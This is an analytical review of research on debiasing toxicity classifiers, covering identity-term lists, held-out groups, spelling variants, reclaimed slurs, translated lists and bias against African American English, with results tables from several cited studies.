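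Still, the average improvement did nothing for the worst case. The team's summary page under the same title lists "gay" and "black" as held-out terms in its example sentences. "Some people are gay" scored 0.987 without debiasing and 0.988 with augmentation. (The blindness scores for these examples are hard to interpret. "Straight", "Jewish" and "Muslim" get different scores, which shouldn't happen if all three were on the list and the model saw the same placeholder for each.)

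Whether "gay" was on the list probably also explains why the held-out terms started with a much larger gap than the listed terms in the replication, but a smaller gap in the original. The word was held out in the replication and listed in the original, and with so few held-out terms, one badly affected word can dominate the result.

### Taking "woman" and "women" off the list

Sometimes a list misses a group. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues simulated this in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, using a BERT classifier for misogynous tweets. They trained it on 4,000 English tweets with the SOC penalty and the word list of Kennedy and colleagues. Then they removed "woman" and "women" from the list, which left words such as "Muslim", "gay" and "Mexican", and retrained the classifier. They tested for bias on 1,464 template sentences about women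 and for accuracy on 1,000 real tweets. All figures are percentages averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Subgroup AUC, templates | BPSN AUC, templates | F1 for misogyny, real tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 71.0 | 66.6 | 70.2 |
| Penalty with the full list | 78.1 | 76.6 | 60.5 |
| Penalty without "woman" and "women" | 68.6 | 67.4 | 43.7 |

Removing the two words from the list eliminated the gain. The model with the incomplete list scored lower on subgroup AUC than the model without debiasing, though it scored slightly higher on BPSN AUC, the measure closest to false alarms. Attanasio and colleagues consider the drop a serious weakness of list-based methods.

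But the result with the full list is more encouraging than they suggest. The template sentences use twelve terms: woman, women, girl, girls, mother, daughter, sister, wife, girlfriend, lady, ladies and she. Only "woman" and "women" are on the full list. Each term has its own subgroup AUC, so an improvement for "woman" can't directly raise the figure for "wife". If only the two listed terms had improved, each would have had to gain about 43 points to raise the average of all twelve by 7.1, which is possible only if both started below about 57. Some of the gain therefore probably came from unlisted words such as "girl" and "wife". Taken at face value, the results show that the penalty's effect carries over from "woman" to its near-synonyms, but not from "Muslim" or "gay" to "woman".

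The evidence for both halves of that conclusion is weak. Results with the SOC penalty had a standard deviation of 37% over the ten runs, compared with 13% for the paper's proposed method. The paper doesn't make clear what these percentages refer to, but even a standard deviation of 15 points would give the difference between two ten-run averages a standard error of almost 7 points. That is about as large as the gain from the full list, and not much smaller than the 9.5-point drop after removing the two words.

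The results on real tweets are another reason for caution. Debiasing with the full list improved AUC on artificial sentences but made detection of actual misogyny much worse, lowering F1 by 10 points. With the incomplete list, F1 fell by about 27 points. This is strange, because words like "Muslim" and "Mexican" are presumably rare in tweets collected to study misogyny, and a penalty on rare words should have little effect. Perhaps training failed in some runs.

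Another experiment in the same paper had a less encouraging result. The team trained BERT on tweets attacking many kinds of people and tested it on Dixon and colleagues' fifty terms, only nine of which are on the list that the penalty used. Average subgroup AUC was 69.4 without debiasing and 56.2 with it. If the nine listed terms had caused the whole fall, each would have lost more than 70 points, so scores for many unlisted terms must have fallen too. An unusually high share of the training tweets, 88%, were labeled hateful, which may have made the penalty work poorly. Even so, debiasing on a short list can evidently harm the groups it leaves out.

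### Leaving out a whole kind of group

Schäfer, Heid and Klinger (2024), in *Hierarchical Adversarial Correction to Mitigate Identity Term Bias in Toxicity Detection*, trained BERT on a sample of Civil Comments from which they had removed every comment that mentioned a religion, then tested it on 7,514 comments that did mention one.

Their method uses labels for groups instead of a list of words. BERT turns each comment into a vector, from which one small classifier predicts toxicity. Three others try to predict whether the comment names a group, what kind of group it is (for example, a religion or a gender) and which of 24 specific groups it is. Training then updates BERT's weights θ in two directions at once. For a single group classifier, the update is

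θ ← θ − η (∂J_tox/∂θ − λ ∂J_group/∂θ)

where η is the step size and J_tox and J_group are the losses for predicting toxicity and the group. With a positive λ, each step makes toxicity easier to predict from the vector and the group harder to predict. This is called adversarial training, because the group classifier keeps trying to recover the information that BERT is losing. With a negative λ, BERT learns to represent the group instead. The researchers could therefore remove the identity of the group while keeping the fact that the comment names one.

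For comparison, they tried masking, which hides words strongly associated with any of the labelled groups. The table gives the F1 score for toxic comments after training without religion.

| Model | Comments not about religion | Comments about religion |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Masking associated words | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Unlearning whether a comment names any group | 0.58 | 0.57 |
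| Unlearning which group it names | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Unlearning which group, keeping the kind of group | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Unlearning the group and its kind, keeping the fact that there is one | 0.63 | 0.58 |

The gains on religion are only 0.01 to 0.02, but there was little to recover. When the training data did include religion, the model without debiasing scored 0.60 on comments mentioning Christians, 0.59 for Muslims and 0.62 for Jews. Leaving religion out therefore seems to have worsened the scores by only about 0.03, and the best correction recovered more than half of that. This would be respectable transfer if it held up in further runs, but the team trained each model only once, and differences this small can easily arise by chance.

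Masking made results worse for both kinds of comments. With the full training data, a rule based on word statistics chose 751 words to mask, including "world" and "europe" for "Muslim". The researchers who introduced this method had reviewed the words by hand, so a more careful version might do better. Unlearning whether a comment names any group didn't help with religion and lowered F1 elsewhere from 0.65 to 0.58. Schäfer and colleagues conclude that the presence of a target is useful for recognising toxicity, so a classifier should discard information about which group a comment names but keep the information that it names one.

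This was also an easier problem than the one Garg and colleagues set. The training data had no comments about religion, so the classifier could not learn from those data to associate "Muslim" with toxicity. On a real platform, the training data usually contain the unlisted word. The experiment is therefore better evidence about groups that are new to a classifier than about groups for which it has already learned a shortcut. F1 also combines false alarms with missed toxicity, so the gain could come from a reduction in either.

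Debiasing that targets two kinds of group can succeed with one and fail with the other. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) compares several methods on two collections of comments, Jigsaw and Civil Comments. On Jigsaw, causal debiasing reduced religious bias in every model but didn't reduce gender bias in any. On Civil Comments, it reduced gender bias in every model but religious bias in only one. Only augmentation with swaps reduced bias for every type of group in every model on both datasets. The methods targeted all the groups compared, so the paper doesn't test transfer to groups outside the list. Nobody appears to have published a test of list-based debiasing on held-out groups using the much larger language models of 2025 and 2026.

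### Groups with too little data to test

There is hardly any text to test on for many of the groups that lists omit. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the three most frequent groups in HateXplain make up 44.4% of the examples with a group label, while the ten least frequent together make up 2.7%.

A term list and a test set can cover different parts of the same group, as they do for disability. All three disability terms on the template list refer to physical disabilities. In the Civil Comments test set that Schäfer and colleagues used, only 544 of about 43,000 comments mention a disability, and 511 of those mention a psychiatric or mental illness. The other 33 mention only physical, intellectual or other disabilities. Someone who debiased a classifier with the fifty terms and tested it on these comments would learn almost nothing about blind or deaf people. They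 could learn whether the benefit reaches people with a mental illness, but they would have to score those comments separately, because 511 comments barely affect an average over the whole test set.

Schäfer and colleagues break down their results by group for models trained on all the data. For comments about mental illness, F1 was 0.65 without debiasing and between 0.66 and 0.70 with the four adversarial corrections. Masking reduced it to 0.58. The corrected models ranged from 0.48 to 0.62 for atheists, compared with 0.52 without debiasing, and from 0.50 to 0.58 for Asian people, compared with 0.53. Adversarial correction improved F1 for the less frequent groups in about two-thirds of cases. These groups had labels during training, so this is evidence about rare groups on the list, not about groups missing from it. Each group had only a few hundred comments and each model was run once, so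 the individual figures are too noisy to rank the methods.

*PersonaHate* addresses thin data by using eight language models to write short monologues about 34 groups, in the voices of 2,285 invented speakers. The training set contains about 67,000 of these texts, labelled by six automatic judges. Half are hateful, and the numbers for each group are nearly equal. For groups on which detectors performed poorly, training on all 34 groups worked better than training on the affected group alone. This suggests that examples about one group help a classifier judge texts about another. But a penalty on the importance of a few words contains much less information than full examples of hateful and harmless text, which provide plenty of context, so there is no reason to expect it to transfer equally well.

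Caste is not among the fifty template terms, the words that Kennedy and colleagues penalised or the 24 labels in Civil Comments. The instructions for the *PersonaHate* judges define hate speech by race, ethnicity, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability and origin, but not caste. The experiments described here provide no evidence on whether debiasing on the usual terms would reduce false alarms for a word like "Dalit" or cause a classifier to miss abuse of Dalits.

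The template list includes a few nationalities, but not Nigerians, Poles or Pakistanis. Garg and colleagues report only an average over all their held-out terms, so the result for any nationality among them is unknown.

### When the error is missed abuse

A classifier can also harm a group by missing abuse of its members, and debiasing can add to this problem. For each pair of identity terms, Garg and colleagues compared the shares of toxic comments that the classifier caught. The average difference rose from 8.2 percentage points without debiasing to 11.2 with the strongest pairing, while the corresponding difference for harmless comments fell from 8.4 to 4.1 points.

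It would be natural to assume that classifiers miss the most abuse of groups that lists and datasets neglect, but the pattern is less tidy. The *PersonaHate* team tested Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, on 7,838 machine-written texts with a fairly even spread of groups:

| Kind of group | Hateful texts missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 14.9% | 89.6 |
| Origin | 17.3% | 87.8 |
| Disability | 18.8% | 85.1 |
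| Race | 20.5% | 83.4 |
| Gender | 22.7% | 84.2 |
| Sexuality | 27.0% | 78.3 |

Llama Guard 3 did better on disability and origin, which short lists often cover poorly, than on sexuality, which is usually prominent on them. Among individual groups, its F1 was lowest for straight people (63.5), men (73.8) and Native Americans (79.1). Straight people and men are on the usual lists but are not typical targets of online hate, so a classifier may have seen few examples of abuse against them. Native Americans are missing from Dixon and colleagues' terms. The amount and kind of text available about a group may matter more than whether the group is on a list. But Llama Guard 3 was not debiased on a list of identity terms, so these figures can't show which matters more.

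Current language models can be given a list of groups in their instructions, and leaving a group off that list can have a direct effect. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four models from Chinese developers on HateCheck, a suite of English test sentences. They used 421 sentence frames that are identical for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. For each group, they calculated how much more often a model missed hateful sentences about that group than the same sentences about the other six.

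They then repeated the test with HateCheck's definition of hate speech in the prompt. The definition lists protected characteristics, including sex and national or ethnic origin, but not immigration status. For one model, Hy4 Preview, the excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 percentage points. The model missed 13 hateful sentences that it had caught without the definition, and the reason it gave was that "immigrants are not listed among the protected groups in the provided definition". This explanation is credible because these errors appeared only when the definition was in the prompt, although a model's explanation isn't always the real cause of its answer.

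Being on the list didn't solve the problem for women either. Hy4 missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups. With a definition that explicitly included sex, the gap was still 6.7 points, a change within the margin of error. In most of these cases, the model described the abuse as personal dislike of an individual, although it recognised the same wording as an attack on a group when the target was, for example, trans people.

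False alarms were spread much more evenly across groups in this test. One of the four models, GLM-5.3-Flash, flagged 10.4% of harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But 8 of its 13 false alarms about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some of the groups. On sentence templates that were identical for all seven groups, the excess for Black people was 3.6 percentage points, and the lower end of the margin of error was just above zero.

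## Does it cover other spellings, names and translations for the same group?

A debiasing list contains specific terms, but people refer to the same group in many ways. The fifty template terms include "jewish" but not "Jews", which was among the words that caused the most false alarms in the 2025 audit by Hartmann and colleagues. Whether debiasing on one form also helps with another depends partly on how the classifier splits text into tokens.

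### How a classifier reads a variant

In older networks that give every word its own vector, "gay" and "gays" start out as unrelated as "gay" and "table", unless the vectors were pretrained on other text. A spelling outside the vocabulary typically shares one vector with all other unknown words. Debiasing on "gay" doesn't carry over to such a misspelling, but there may be no false positives to remove, because the network never learned to associate that particular spelling with toxicity. The variants that most need debiasing are the common ones that often appear in toxic comments.

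BERT-type models instead build rare words out of sub-word pieces from a fixed vocabulary. The program that does the splitting takes the longest piece that matches the start of the word, then does the same with the rest. Suppose the list contains "muslim", and a made-up vocabulary contains the pieces "muslim", "muslims", "mus", "lm" and "ah":

| Word in the comment | Pieces the model receives | Contains the listed piece? |
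|---|---|---|
| muslim | muslim | yes |
| muslimah (a Muslim woman) | muslim + ah | yes |
| muslims | muslims | no |
| muslm | mus + lm | no |

If debiasing only moves the vector for "muslim", it also helps "muslimah", which is split into pieces that include "muslim", but it doesn't help "muslims", which is common enough to have its own vector. Changes to the shared weights could still help "muslims", since its vector is probably close to that of "muslim". The misspelling "muslm" is harder to help, because its pieces also occur in unrelated words and the model has to infer from context that it refers to a group. Adding the plural to the list is easy, and Kennedy and colleagues' list has separate entries for "woman" and "women".

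Character-level models process text letter by letter, so "muslim" and "muslm" give them almost the same input. *Charformer* (2021) introduced a network that learns during training how to group neighbouring characters. On comments from Wikipedia and Civil Comments, character-level models detected toxicity better than a sub-word version of Google's language model T5. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe a Charformer model for Perspective and report that it beat strong baselines on several kinds of difficult text, including disguised words that people can still read. Perspective still used it, according to *Digital Guardians* (2025).

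Debiasing might extend to misspelled identity terms, since they are so similar to the correct spellings, but better detection of misspelled abuse doesn't show that it does. The original learned association between identity terms and toxicity would extend to misspellings in the same way, so a character-level model could also wrongly flag misspellings that a sub-word model doesn't.

### Misspelled hate in HateCheck

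The best-known spelling tests are part of HateCheck, the suite that Wang and Song used to compare groups. To design it, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) interviewed 21 employees of 16 organisations that work on online hate, and combined their concerns with known weaknesses from earlier research. HateCheck contains 3,728 short English texts in 29 tests, 18 with hateful texts and 11 with harmless texts that resemble them. Five annotators labelled every text. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the team dropped the text and all others from the same template.

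Five of the tests use altered spellings. The team ran them on two BERT models, each trained on a different set of tweets, and on the December 2020 version of Perspective. The table gives the percentage of texts that each classifier correctly marked as hateful. The last two rows average the published results, weighted by the number of texts in each test.

| Texts, all hateful | BERT, 25,000 tweets | BERT, 100,000 tweets | Perspective |
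|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring letters swapped | 69.9 | 58.6 | 88.7 |
| Letters missing | 59.3 | 47.9 | 74.3 |
| Space between words missing | 68.1 | 51.1 | 80.1 |
| Spaces added inside words | 43.9 | 37.6 | 74.0 |
| Digits in place of letters | 48.0 | 43.9 | 68.2 |
| All altered spellings | 57 | 47 | 76 |
| All normal spellings | 83 | 73 | 95 |

A fourth classifier, the commercial service SiftNinja, caught only 9% of all hateful texts, so little can be learned from its spelling results. Perspective's lead cannot be due to the Charformer model, which Jigsaw did not present until 2022.

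These tests measure missed hate, while debiasing is mainly meant to reduce false alarms. The examples Röttger and colleagues print also alter the abusive word and leave the identity term intact, as in "I haet" followed by the name of a group. HateCheck includes harmless sentences such as "We are a group of ___", with the identity term spelled correctly. The two BERT models wrongly flagged 79% and 41% of these, and Perspective flagged 16%. HateCheck has no matching test with the identity term misspelled, so it can't show whether a repair for "muslim" also works for "muslm".

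Language models have since improved a lot on the spelling tests, though unevenly. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) tested three of them with several definitions of hate speech and averaged the errors. Llama 3 missed 8% of the hateful texts with added spaces and 6% of those with digits. Mistral missed 33% and 27%, and Flan-T5 missed 25% and 22%.

The four models that Wang and Song tested in September 2026 scored between 95% and 97% on the whole HateCheck suite, where the score is the average of a model's accuracy on hateful texts and its accuracy on harmless ones. By the same measure, the two BERT models had scored 56% and 57%, and Perspective 69%. Of the four newer models, Hy4 Preview missed the most hateful texts against women. It missed 32, of which 9 (28%) had altered spellings. Altered spellings make up 30% of all hateful texts in HateCheck, so they don't seem to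 have caused this model extra trouble. However, HateCheck has been public for years, and current models may have seen its texts in training.

Some people also change spellings deliberately to get abuse past a classifier, and no fixed list can anticipate every change.

### Reclaimed slurs

Members of a group sometimes use a slur among themselves as a sign of pride or friendship. Debiasing lists usually leave slurs out, so debiasing doesn't directly help with these uses. HateCheck has 81 harmless texts with reclaimed slurs. Before including them, the team asked people from the groups concerned whether the uses were realistic. The table shows the percentage of these texts that each classifier did not flag. The figure for Perspective on "queer" is calculated from its overall result.

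| Reclaimed word | Texts | BERT, 25,000 tweets | BERT, 100,000 tweets | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-group spelling of the n-word | 19 | 89.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Two slurs for gay men | 32 | 0 | 6.2 | 0 |
| queer | 15 | 0 | 73.3 | 80 |
| bitch | 15 | 100 | 93.3 | 73.3 |

Of these words, only "queer" is among the fifty template terms. Perspective did well on it, but Jigsaw's earlier debiasing may not explain this, since one of the BERT models did almost as well without any. The two BERT models have the same design, so their results must differ mostly because of their training data. In the smaller set of tweets, 77% had the label "offensive", which the team counted as non-hateful. That may be why the model trained on them classified the in-group spelling of the n-word as non-hateful.

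Newer models still misjudge reclaimed slurs. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Llama 3 was wrong about 71% of the reclaimed-slur texts, though it did well on misspelled hate. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) compared eight language models and moderation systems with the judgments of community members on 300 posts. No system agreed with the community members reliably, and all did worst on language reclaimed in Black communities. Adding explicit definitions of reclaimed use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions.

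### Names and references that take several words

A comment can also refer to a group without using any term for it. Personal names often do this, and the usual lists don't contain them. In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) tested how much names change a toxicity classifier's scores. In 1,000 comments from each of four sources, including Reddit and Facebook, they replaced a pronoun such as "he" or "she" with the names of controversial public figures. For the average comment, the highest and lowest scores differed by 0.10 to 0.12 depending on the name.

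Differences of this size can change which comments the classifier flags. The researchers compared the comments it flagged when they contained the pronoun with those it flagged when they contained a name instead. Of the comments flagged in at least one version, between 10% and 40% were flagged in only one, depending on the threshold. Scores also tended to change more for comments whose original toxicity score was low, which is where false alarms arise.

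The experiment shows that a classifier can score a comment as more toxic because of a name in it, and a penalty on the word "Muslim" never applies to a comment that contains only "Mohammed". The names belonged to famous people with reputations of their own, so the experiment doesn't show that "Mohammed" raises a score because many Muslims have that name. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest using the same test for nationality, caste and religion, since names often signal all three.

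Other references are spread over several words. Lohia (2022), in *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification*, gives the example of a statue of Christ in a church. Replacing only "Christ" with "Vishnu" puts a Hindu god in a church. His method finds all the sensitive words in a text and replaces them separately and together, so "She is going to church" produces copies such as "She is going to temple" and "He is going to temple". Three sensitive words with one replacement each give 2³ − 1 = 7 possible copies. A grammar checker and language models then remove the unrealistic ones.

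This produces better swaps, but it still depends on a list, which now has to include "church" and "temple" as well as the names of religions. One extension, by Lohia, also replaces words that strongly influence the classifier with their opposites. It turns "a polite white man" into "a rude black woman" and keeps the original label. That would be a mistake for a toxicity classifier, because calling someone rude can change the correct label.

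*Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* gives a rough measure of how much a word list misses. The researchers chose keywords for each group by their frequency in 450,000 Civil Comments texts, then pruned the lists by hand. They replaced the keywords in 20 harmless comments per group and checked whether any reference to the group remained. None remained in about 92% of comments about sexual orientation, 80% of those about Islam, 58% about Judaism and 42% about transgender people.

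These percentages are rough because there were so few comments, and they mix two kinds of failure. In some comments, the list had no replacement for a keyword, such as "Israel". In others, the replacement still pointed to the group. For example, *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* notes that people rarely write "cisgender athletes" unless they are discussing transgender ones. References that depend on general knowledge are the hardest for a word list to handle. One comment mentioned headscarves, and another used the abbreviation JPFO, for Jews for the Preservation of Firearms Ownership. The paper offers only a conjecture about whether such indirect references raise toxicity scores as much as the group's name does.

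### Translating the list

Lists are much easier to find in English than in other languages, so translating an English one is an obvious shortcut. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* tested this with Italian tweets about women. Attanasio and colleagues translated Kennedy and colleagues' word list with Google Translate, keeping both the masculine and feminine forms where Italian has two. They trained BERT on 5,000 tweets, applying the SOC penalty to the translated words, and measured bias on 1,908 template sentences with 18 terms for women.

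Subgroup AUC was 45.5 with the translated list and 47.3 without debiasing, and the researchers conclude that simple translation is not an option. But the 1.8-point difference means little, because no model in the Italian comparison could tell hateful template sentences from harmless ones. All of them scored below the 50 expected from guessing, including the researchers' own list-free method at 48.6. The classifier without debiasing worked well on real tweets, with an F1 of 83.6 for misogyny, which suggests that the template sentences were too unlike its training data.

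The experiment also has no version with a list written in Italian, so even a large drop in AUC would not show whether the translation or the penalty itself caused it. The same penalty had already lowered AUC in one of the paper's English tests, which involved no translation.

Another result in the same paper is a better reason to doubt translated lists. The researchers looked for words that the Italian classifier processed with little regard to context, which they treat as a sign of overfitting. "Bella" (beautiful) and "pezzo" (piece) were among the top ten. Neither names a group, so a translated list of English identity terms would miss both. Some English entries also have no counterpart in other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which extends the suite to ten more languages, leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalents.

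Training on full data in one language carries over to others better than a list of words could, but still unevenly. In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) trained Llama 3 on hate speech in one language at a time and tested it on 14 languages. After training on English, it reached an F1 of 78 on French, compared with 94 after training on French. The models often recognized open slurs and threats across languages but tended to miss sarcasm and historical allusions from other cultures. The experiment involved no debiasing, so it is only indirect evidence about translated lists.

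### Longer lists

A longer list can close some of these gaps. *TIDE* (2023) presents a large lexicon of identity terms called TIDAL, which starts from public sources such as the glossary of the LGBTQ organisation GLAAD. Linguists and software then add grammatical variants, common misspellings and combinations of an identity term with a noun for a person. That could cover "muslims" and "muslm", provided the debiasing method can use the new entries. Identity swaps can put a rare spelling into many training comments, but instance weighting and explanation regularisation can only act on words already in the training data. A longer list also catches more words with other meanings, such as "black" in "black coffee". *TIDE* addresses this by recording contexts that help distinguish the two uses. Adding terms without such care can do harm, as it did when Schäfer and colleagues masked hundreds of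 automatically chosen words.

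## Does it reduce bias against dialects?

Debiasing on a word list probably does little to reduce bias against speakers of African American English, and it may even make a classifier wrongly flag more of their posts. Chuang, Gao and colleagues (2021) came closest to testing this directly in *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization*. They debiased a classifier with a list of identity terms, slurs and swear words, and its false positive rate on tweets in African American English rose from 16.9% to 19.6%. Nearly all other studies debias on the dialect itself, so they show whether developers who already know about the problem can reduce it, but not whether debiasing on a word list does.

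### What a list of groups misses

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, report toxicity scores from Perspective for phrases in dialect and their equivalents. "I saw his ass yesterday" scored 95%, while "I saw him yesterday" scored 6%. A friendly greeting with the in-group spelling of the n-word scored 90%, while "What's up, bro!" scored 7%. Speakers of the dialect understand all four as harmless. Debiasing on a list that contains "gay", "Muslim" and "black" does not directly correct the score of either dialect phrase.

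To see how common the problem is, researchers need to know which tweets are in the dialect. Sap and colleagues, like almost everyone after them, used an automatic detector that Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues built in 2016 from 60 million geolocated tweets and US census data. The detector mainly uses a tweet's words to estimate the probability that it is in African American English or "white-aligned" English.

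Sap and colleagues applied the detector to two widely used collections of tweets. Thomas Davidson and colleagues had gathered about 25,000 tweets by searching for terms from Hatebase, a database of hate speech, and crowdworkers had labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive or neither. Antigoni-Maria Founta and colleagues had collected about 100,000 tweets, labelled hateful, abusive, spam or none. The probability that a tweet was in African American English correlated with the label "offensive" in the Davidson data at 0.42 and with "abusive" in the Founta data at 0.36, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

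No single word explains the correlations between the dialect and the labels. For each word in the vocabulary, Sap and colleagues left out the tweets that contained it and recalculated the correlations, and almost all of them held up. The exception was the label "hateful" in the Founta data, whose correlation with the dialect fell from 0.14 to 0.05 without tweets containing the in-group spelling of the n-word. A dozen common words together could still account for much of the pattern, but these results mean that adding one or two entries to a debiasing list won't remove it.

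More recent studies still find the bias. Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, tested Perspective, the open-source Detoxify models and three sentiment tools on tweets, YouTube text and two sets of spoken interviews. Most of the methods were biased against expressions from African American English. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that the popular model toxic-bert gave text in the dialect an average toxicity score 1.8 times as high as text in standard American English, and an average "identity hate" score 8.8 times as high. However, average scores don't show how many harmless texts a site would wrongly remove.

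### Biased labels

The main problem with identity terms is that the training data has too few harmless comments containing words like "gay". For dialect, many of the labels seem to be wrong. Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*, compared how often tweets in each dialect were labeled toxic. In the Davidson data, 98% of tweets in African American English were, compared with 80% of those in white-aligned English. In the Founta data, the shares were 84% and 26%.

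Part of the difference could come from how the tweets were selected, so Sap and colleagues ran an experiment on the labelling itself. They asked crowdworkers about 1,351 tweets, with five answers per tweet and different workers for each version of the task. Some workers saw only the tweet. Others also saw its detected dialect, or a note on the likely race of its author. These are the shares of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English:

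| What workers saw | Could be offensive to someone | Offensive to me |
|---|---|---|
| Only the tweet | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| The tweet and its dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| The tweet and the author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

If "maybe" counts as half a "yes", the average for "offensive to someone" fell from 0.55 to 0.44 with either kind of information. For "offensive to me", only the fall with information about race, from 0.33 to 0.25, was statistically significant.

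The instructions also told workers that the in-group spelling of the n-word and the suffix "-ass" are considered harmless in African American English. Some workers may simply have followed that guidance, and Sap and colleagues add that people who don't want to seem prejudiced may answer differently. About three-quarters of the workers were white. The experiment shows that labels depend heavily on what annotators know about the dialect, but it doesn't show exactly how many of the original labels are wrong.

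Annotators' attitudes also matter. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites a 2022 follow-up by Sap and others in which people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Sabadin and colleagues also point out that English has more training data than any other language, so a shortage of data can't fully explain the bias.

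Classifiers learn the pattern from the labels. Sap and colleagues trained a small neural network on each collection. The one trained on the Davidson data wrongly marked 46.3% of non-offensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. "Non-offensive" includes tweets labelled as hate speech, so not all of these errors are false alarms on harmless tweets. With the Founta data, the corresponding error rates for the label "abusive" were 26.0% and 4.5%. Both networks were also more likely to mark a tweet as harmless, contrary to its label, if it was in white-aligned English.

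Biased labels also distort the false positive rate. If annotators mark a harmless tweet as toxic and the classifier flags it, the flag counts as correct. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) therefore treats measured rates for African American English as lower bounds. The rate is also imprecise when few tweets in the dialect are labeled non-toxic. In Halevy and colleagues' Davidson test set, only 2.5% of the 502 tweets in the dialect, about 13, had that label, so one extra false positive raises the rate by almost 8 percentage points.

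Suppose a classifier reproduced the Founta labels perfectly. It would flag 84% of tweets in African American English and 26% of white-aligned ones, yet have a false positive rate of zero for both. Halevy and colleagues add a measure that doesn't use the labels, called disparate impact:

disparate impact = share of African American English tweets passed as non-toxic / share of white-aligned tweets passed as non-toxic

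They give 0.8 to 1.2 as the acceptable range. A classifier that reproduced the labels perfectly would score 0.16/0.74 = 0.22. A weakness of the measure is that it relies on abuse being equally common in both sets of tweets. Founta and colleagues selected tweets partly by negative sentiment and Hatebase phrases, which may have brought in different kinds of tweets for each dialect.

### Word lists, filters and dialect on the same tweets

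In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared several kinds of debiasing for a RoBERTa-large classifier, using 86,000 tweets from the Founta data. They dropped the spam and merged "abusive" and "hateful" into a single toxic label, which covered 32,000 of the tweets.

Their word list has three parts. The first has harmless words for minority identities, such as "gay", "female" and "Muslim". The second has slurs and other identity words that may offend, including reclaimed ones like "queer". The third has swear words that don't refer to any group.

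The debiasing method, Learned-Mixin, trains RoBERTa together with a simple classifier that sees only how often the listed words occur. During training, the two combine their probabilities for each label:

p̂ ∝ p · bᵍ

Here p is RoBERTa's probability, b is the simple classifier's, and g, which the model learns for each tweet, sets how much b counts. For example, if g = 1 and a tweet full of swear words gets a 90% probability of being toxic from the simple classifier and 50% from RoBERTa, the combined probability is 90%. If the tweet is toxic, the loss is 0.11, compared with 0.69 for RoBERTa alone, so there is little pressure on RoBERTa to learn from the swear words. If the tweet is harmless, the loss is 2.3, which pushes RoBERTa to learn what else in the tweet shows that it is harmless. After training, only RoBERTa is used.

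For dialect-based debiasing, the simple classifier sees the detector's dialect probabilities instead of word counts.

Zhou and colleagues also tried filtering the training data without specifying which bias to remove. AFLite removes tweets whose labels linear models can easily predict. DataMaps sorts tweets into easy, ambiguous and hard ones based on the classifier's confidence in the correct label over the course of training. Each filter kept a third of the data, and a random third served as a control. Finally, the team tried correcting the labels of 954 tweets.

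The last column of the table comes from a separate set of 12,000 tweets by people who had reported their race in a survey. These tweets have no toxicity labels, so the column gives the percentage of African American authors' tweets flagged as toxic minus the percentage for white authors. The other figures are percentages averaged over three runs.

| Method | F1, all tweets | False positives, harmless identity terms | False positives, swear words | False positives, African American English | Black–white gap in flagging, points |
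|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 92.3 | 10.2 | 64.7 | 16.8 | 5.4 |
| Debiasing on swear words | 85.6 | 14.0 | 43.7 | not reported | not reported |
| Debiasing on the whole word list | 86.9 | 11.2 | 44.6 | not reported | not reported |
| Debiasing on dialect | 92.3 | not reported | not reported | 16.1 | 5.1 |
| Random third of the data | 92.2 | 9.3 | 67.2 | 16.7 | 5.0 |
| AFLite | 91.9 | 11.3 | 68.0 | 16.8 | 4.3 |
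| DataMaps, ambiguous tweets | 92.5 | 7.4 | 64.4 | 16.0 | 5.4 |
| DataMaps, hard tweets | 92.6 | 6.3 | 62.0 | 13.7 | 5.3 |
| DataMaps, easy tweets | 91.9 | 5.9 | 60.3 | 19.5 | 7.8 |
| Relabelling 954 tweets | 91.6 | not reported | not reported | 12.7 | 3.7 |

Debiasing on the word list greatly reduced false alarms on swear words but made the classifier considerably less accurate. It didn't help with harmless identity terms, even though they were on the list. Their false alarm rate rose from 10.2% to 11.2%, which is within the variation between runs. For slurs and reclaimed words, which aren't in the table, the rate fell from 85.7% to 71.4%. However, all the published percentages are consistent with a test set containing only 14 harmless tweets of this kind, and if so, the improvement was two fewer false alarms.

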